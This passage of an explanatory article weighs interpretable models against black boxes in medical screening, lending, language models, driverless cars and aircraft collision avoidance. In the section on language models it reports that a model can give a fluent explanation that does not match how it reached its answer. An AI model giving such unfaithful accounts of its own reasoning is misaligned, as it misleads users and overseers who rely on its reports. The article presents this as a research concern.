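If doctors used the network on 10,000 people, 200 of whom had a weak heart, it would flag about 173 of those 200, along with about 1,400 people whose hearts pump normally. Only about one in nine flagged people would have the condition. An ultrasound scan can confirm or rule it out, so the network mainly helps doctors decide who gets a scan. In a later randomised trial with 22,641 adults, Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues found that giving the network's results to primary care teams raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with weak pumping from 1.6% to 2.1%.

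An interpretable model would help less here than it does with pneumonia records. A doctor knows enough about asthma to reject the claim that it protects people. But if a prototype network showed her that a stretch of the trace resembled one from a patient with a weak heart, no medical knowledge would help her judge the match. Prototypes are also less developed for signals than for images. In Elhadri and colleagues' survey, 42 papers concerned images and only four concerned sequences. An interpretable model could still reveal an irrelevant cue, such as interference from one make of machine, or point researchers to a sign that nobody had noticed.

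The scan protects only people the network flags. In the example, about 27 people with weak hearts would get a reassuring result, and their doctors might not check it. A hospital can find out how often the network misses a weak heart by scanning a random sample of the people it clears.

### Language models as decision aids

Large language models can suggest a diagnosis from a patient's notes, assess a loan application or rank job applicants. They are neural networks with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and no interpretable model of similar general ability is known. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that AI's opacity keeps it out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour.

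A language model can write a fluent explanation of its answer that does not match the computation that produced it. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives people more to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this check may be getting weaker because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

Researchers have also tried to work out the calculation itself. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. In December 2026 Lindsey, a member of the team, wrote that it had moved much of its effort over the previous year to work that could help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate why current models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for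 Interpretability*.

One of the newer methods translates a model's internal activity into text. Like LIME and SHAP, it is a post hoc method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can sound plausible and be wrong.

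Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, have a job that people can understand. A preliminary check of one language model suggested that about 90% of its neurons had one main job and that only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Others doubt that this makes much difference. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

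Even if Cammarata is right, nobody could follow a model's decision on a loan application. As with boosted trees, the model would have too many readable parts for a person to combine in their head.

A bank could instead use the language model only to extract facts from an application, such as income and length of employment, and have a loan officer check them against the documents. A point score or an EBM could then predict default from the checked facts. This is a concept bottleneck in which a person can verify each feature, and it avoids the hidden information problem if the second model receives only the checked values. The bank would lose whatever the language model could have inferred from the rest of the text, and it would have to measure the effect on accuracy using its own loans.

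## When a safety-critical system needs a black box

Developers sometimes say that a task needs a black box when nobody has tried anything else. The evidence so far suggests a stricter test, with three parts:

1. People with the right skills have seriously tried to build an interpretable model, and it performed worse.
2. The difference changes outcomes such as deaths, crashes or wrongful detentions, not only a score such as the AUROC.
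3. The black box keeps its advantage on data from other places and later years.

Neither TabPFN-3 on the loan data nor the AI in the Swedish mammography trial passes the test, because nobody compared either with a strong interpretable model. The test shows whether a system has to be opaque, but it doesn't establish whether the system is safe.

### Rudin's two proposed rules

Rudin suggested two rules that would push companies to try an interpretable model first. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and selling a black box anyway could count as a form of false advertising. The milder rule would require anyone introducing a black box to also report how accurate interpretable methods are.

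Both rules would cost companies money, because companies would have to build a second model even when the black box turned out to be better. Under the ban, they could also lose their licence fees. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could reduce companies' involvement in fields where machine learning might benefit society.

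A harder problem is deciding when two models perform equally well. Baesens and colleagues allowed a difference in AUROC twice as large as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did. If "equal" meant only that a test found no statistically significant difference, almost any two models would count as equal when tested on little enough data. A company also can't prove that no good interpretable model exists, because even when CORELS has found the best possible rule list, a GAM might do better.

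The reporting rule avoids this problem because readers can judge the gap for themselves. But under this rule, a company benefits if its interpretable model does badly. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep companies careful, but critics need the data to show that an attempt was half-hearted. The rule would work better if an independent team built the interpretable model.

Rudin and colleagues think some models probably do not need to be interpretable. They exempt models for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, models whose outputs people can check or correct afterwards, and models that are always right and whose explanations would be trivial, as for a mammogram with no lesion. But no real screening system, including the one in the Swedish trial, is always right.

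The exemption for checkable outputs applies only when there is time to check them. A radiologist can look at a scan again, but nobody can review a car's decision to brake when it has to be made in half a second. Rudin and colleagues say a self-driving car's vision system should be interpretable even if it is very reliable, because if a malfunction caused a crash, there might otherwise be no way to find out why.

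### What a driverless car has to recognise

A driverless car has to find pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights in raw data from cameras and, in some cars, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses). Short rules about pixels fail at this for the same reason they fail to recognize cats in pictures.

Early self-driving systems described each detected object with a short list of facts that a programmer had chosen, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that companies moved away from this because any fixed list leaves out something that matters, such as which way a pedestrian's head is turned. Dmitri Dolgov, co-head of the driverless taxi company Waymo, said of driving, "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." Waymo's networks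 now appear to learn their own description of each object, as a list of numbers.

There is therefore a strong case that perception needs a black box. The prototype networks from the previous section mostly work on small still images, and tracking dozens of moving objects in traffic is much harder.

The rest of the system can be more readable. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned parts. One combines sensor data and lists the objects around the car. A second, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. The third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

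Engineers can compare the list of objects with the real scene and see whether a pedestrian is missing. But the parts also pass each other learned numbers that have no agreed meaning, so the decision depends on more than the readable list, as with leaky concept bottlenecks. Tesla and Wayve, a British company, say that in their systems a single network handles the whole driving task. Tesla's head of AI said the company's earlier modular design was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

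Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. These are the company's own figures, but they measure real injuries, as the second part of the test requires. Because they compare the car with human drivers, they do not show whether every part of the system has to be a neural network.

### Planning a path with a readable formula

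Once the car knows where everything is, its planner has something close to tabular data, such as speeds and distances. A planner can then be a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers published in 2000, sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the gap the driver wants. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, s* is a minimum distance plus the distance covered in a set time. An engineer can check every decision the formula produces by hand. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second, and the car behind has a desired speed of 15 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s². If its desired gap is 2 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds, s* is 17 metres. With a gap of 34 metres, the car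 speeds up at 0.83 m/s², and with a gap of 10 metres it brakes at 3.1 m/s².

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that this old formula beat all the leading learned planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The test was closed-loop, meaning the planner drove a simulated car and had to deal with the results of its own actions. Learned planners did better in open-loop tests, where they only had to predict what a human driver did next.

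The comparison may have favoured the formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that a similar formula controlled the other simulated cars, so the traffic behaved as the planner assumed it would. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the traffic react more realistically, learned planners scored higher, while rule-based planners and a hybrid that used rules to refine a learned plan scored lower. The same flaw may therefore partly explain the finding in *Mosaic* (2026) that hybrids are now the best planners on the original nuPlan.

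In these nuPlan tests, the planner also receives the exact location of everything around it, whereas a real car's perception makes mistakes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) instead puts complete textbook planners into systems that start from sensor data. As the title indicates, the learned planner did not always perform better. The case for a black box is therefore much weaker in planning than in perception.

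### A collision table too big for the aircraft

Aircraft collision avoidance is unusual because the neural network copies a calculation that already exists. The ACAS Xu system tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers used a mathematical model of how encounters develop to calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a table. A situation consists of seven facts: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. For each situation, the table scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

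*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table of 120 million situations that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers could hold only about 120 megabytes. Newer hardware has enough memory, but certifying that hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues tried decision trees first. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave the wrong advice in more than 6% of situations, while a 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in 2%.

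Small errors in the network's scores can change its advice. If the table scores a strong left turn at 10.0 and a weak left turn at 9.8, a network that scores them at 9.8 and 9.9 reverses their order. During training, the researchers therefore gave heavier penalties to errors that could change which option came first. This raised agreement with the table's turning advice from 72–74% to 90–94%.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near-collisions fell from 1.55 per 10,000 with the table to 1.27 with the network. The table's output for any situation is that of the nearest point on its grid, whereas the network's output varies smoothly between points, so the network can outperform the table it copies. But the network took 50 times as long to run. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one combination of previous advice and time until the loss of vertical separation.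 At first these did worse than an updated table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. After changes to the training, their rate fell to 1.45, close enough to the table's that chance could explain the difference.

### An exact copy that also fits

The network seemed necessary in 2018 because the simpler methods its designers tried had failed. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that an exact copy of the table's advice can also fit in memory. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged. For the rule "y is true, and so is x or z", a full tree that asks about all three facts has seven question boxes. A diagram that starts with y needs only three, because it can stop as soon as the answer is known.

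Boniol and colleagues worked with five tables of 944 megabytes each, one for each possible previous advice. Their diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, about 12 megabytes in total, and give the same advice as the tables in every situation.

They also tested five of the 45 small networks against the tables. The networks agreed in 92% to 99% of the situations where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it called for a turn. The high average agreement therefore hid poor agreement where the advice matters most. Some of this mismatch may come from differences between versions, because these tables cover almost four times as many situations as the one Julian and colleagues used. The simulations also showed that a mismatch does not always mean a worse decision.

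The diagrams store only the best advice, not the scores, so they can handle only one other aircraft. When there are several, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each one, and Boniol and colleagues expect that storing the scores would make the diagrams much larger. A network may still be useful for encounters with several aircraft.

The diagrams are not interpretable models either. One has 483,638 question boxes, and the code for all five is about 1.5 million lines long. But unlike the network, they add no errors of their own. Rudin and colleagues' argument does not cover formulas that involve no learning from noisy data, and the original table is arguably such a formula. The network is a borderline case because it learned from the table and its mistakes come from that learning.

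### Proving what a network will never do

A network accepts any distance or angle, so no finite number of tests can cover every input. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for all inputs in a given range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks this way.

Each unit in these networks calculates a weighted sum and outputs max(0, sum), which is the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a tiny network might output max(0, x) + max(0, −x). We can prove that its output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2 by looking for a counterexample in two cases. If x is positive, the output is x, which is at most 2. If x is zero or negative, the output is −x, which is at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the claim holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in this range.

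Within each case, the problem involves only linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Reluplex leaves most units undecided for as long as possible, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Some of the results were:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
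| Never "clear of conflict" in set situations with the other aircraft directly ahead | 42 | Holds for all |
| A good score for "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Holds for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left | 1 | Holds |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time |
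| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Fails |

The failure was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table. The check in the second row took about 110 hours of computing for the 41 networks that passed. The general problem is NP-complete, so it may be impractical to check much larger networks. Katz and colleagues also say that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, and that their precautions against rounding errors do not fully guarantee its results.

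A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. When Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties against the tables, four failed for at least one table. This does not clearly conflict with the earlier proofs, although Boniol and colleagues think it does. Two of the four properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so they must have tested a different version of those two. Katz and colleagues had checked the other two on a single network each, whereas the failures were in tables for different previous advice. Even so, the tables used as the standard for the networks do not always behave as engineers expect, and a perfect copy would repeat any mistakes in them.

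### Operating limits and backup controllers

Engineers can also restrict where a black box operates, or have a simpler system take over from it.

| Safeguard | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input in a stated range | Properties nobody stated, and wrong sensor readings |
| Operating limits | The system runs only in conditions its makers have tested | Rare events within the limits, and changes the system fails to notice |
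| Backup controller | A simpler rule takes over when a monitor detects a problem | Problems the monitor misses, and situations with no safe way out |

A monitor for a car could use the stopping distance, which is

v × t + v² / (2b),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and b the braking strength. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs about 26 metres. The monitor would brake if the planned path brought the car any closer than that to a stationary obstacle at that speed. This guarantee does not depend on how the planner works, but it does depend on the road. If rain halves the braking strength, the car needs 45 metres.

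The monitor also works only if the obstacle has been detected. Waymo says its readable list of objects, which comes from the perception network, makes it possible to check paths while driving. If the check relies on the same list, it will also miss any pedestrian the network misses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the checking layer as independent and says it enforces fixed limits from physics and traffic law. But the layer uses AI, so it is not a simple backup that engineers could verify completely.

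Cars have the advantage that they can usually stop. China's new standard for automated driving requires a car in difficulty to try to stop at the roadside, or at least in its lane, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

A drone about to collide cannot just stop, so its backup has to give good advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design for the ACAS networks that keeps part of the original table. Before the flight, engineers divide the possible situations into boxes, try to confirm that the network is correct in each one, and store the table's entries for those where they cannot. In flight, the system uses the network only if there is no stored entry. This protects against the network's known errors but takes up memory. Boniol and colleagues cite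 at least 65 megabytes for one table, compared with less than 3 for their exact diagram.

### What regulators require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing safety, show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor them on the road. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must still write the global regulation into its own law.

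None of these requirements calls for an interpretable model. Draft guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs describes the competent and careful human driver as a "technology-neutral comparator", so a black box can qualify if its maker presents convincing evidence. The recorded data partly address Rudin and colleagues' concern about unexplained crashes, because investigators may be able to establish that a car failed to detect a pedestrian, though not why its network missed her.

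The rules rely more on manufacturers' safety arguments and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain. Regulators therefore have to judge how a company developed its networks. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal for a UN working group, says that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for making that judgment. The group was still drafting its advice in 2026, but the draft says that a retrained network counts as a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate again.

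European aviation rules are less advanced. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first proposal for regulating AI that assists people or works alongside them, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA wants evidence that a system works safely within a declared set of operating conditions. It treats explainability as the information that users and authorities need to understand a system's purpose and limits. A developer could provide this information for a neural network.

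US law requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration has authorised many neural networks for reading scans on that basis. In 2024 the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts issued non-binding principles that encourage makers to describe a device's performance, its limits and, where possible, the logic behind its output.

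EU law comes closer to addressing Rudin's concern, but it does not require interpretable models either. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Rudin noted that the EU's data protection law requires only an explanation of automated decisions, and that it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate or complete.

Regulators therefore compare a black box with a human driver, a stated safety standard or existing treatment. None of these rules requires a company to compare the black box with the best interpretable model, so a company can get approval without attempting the first part of the test.
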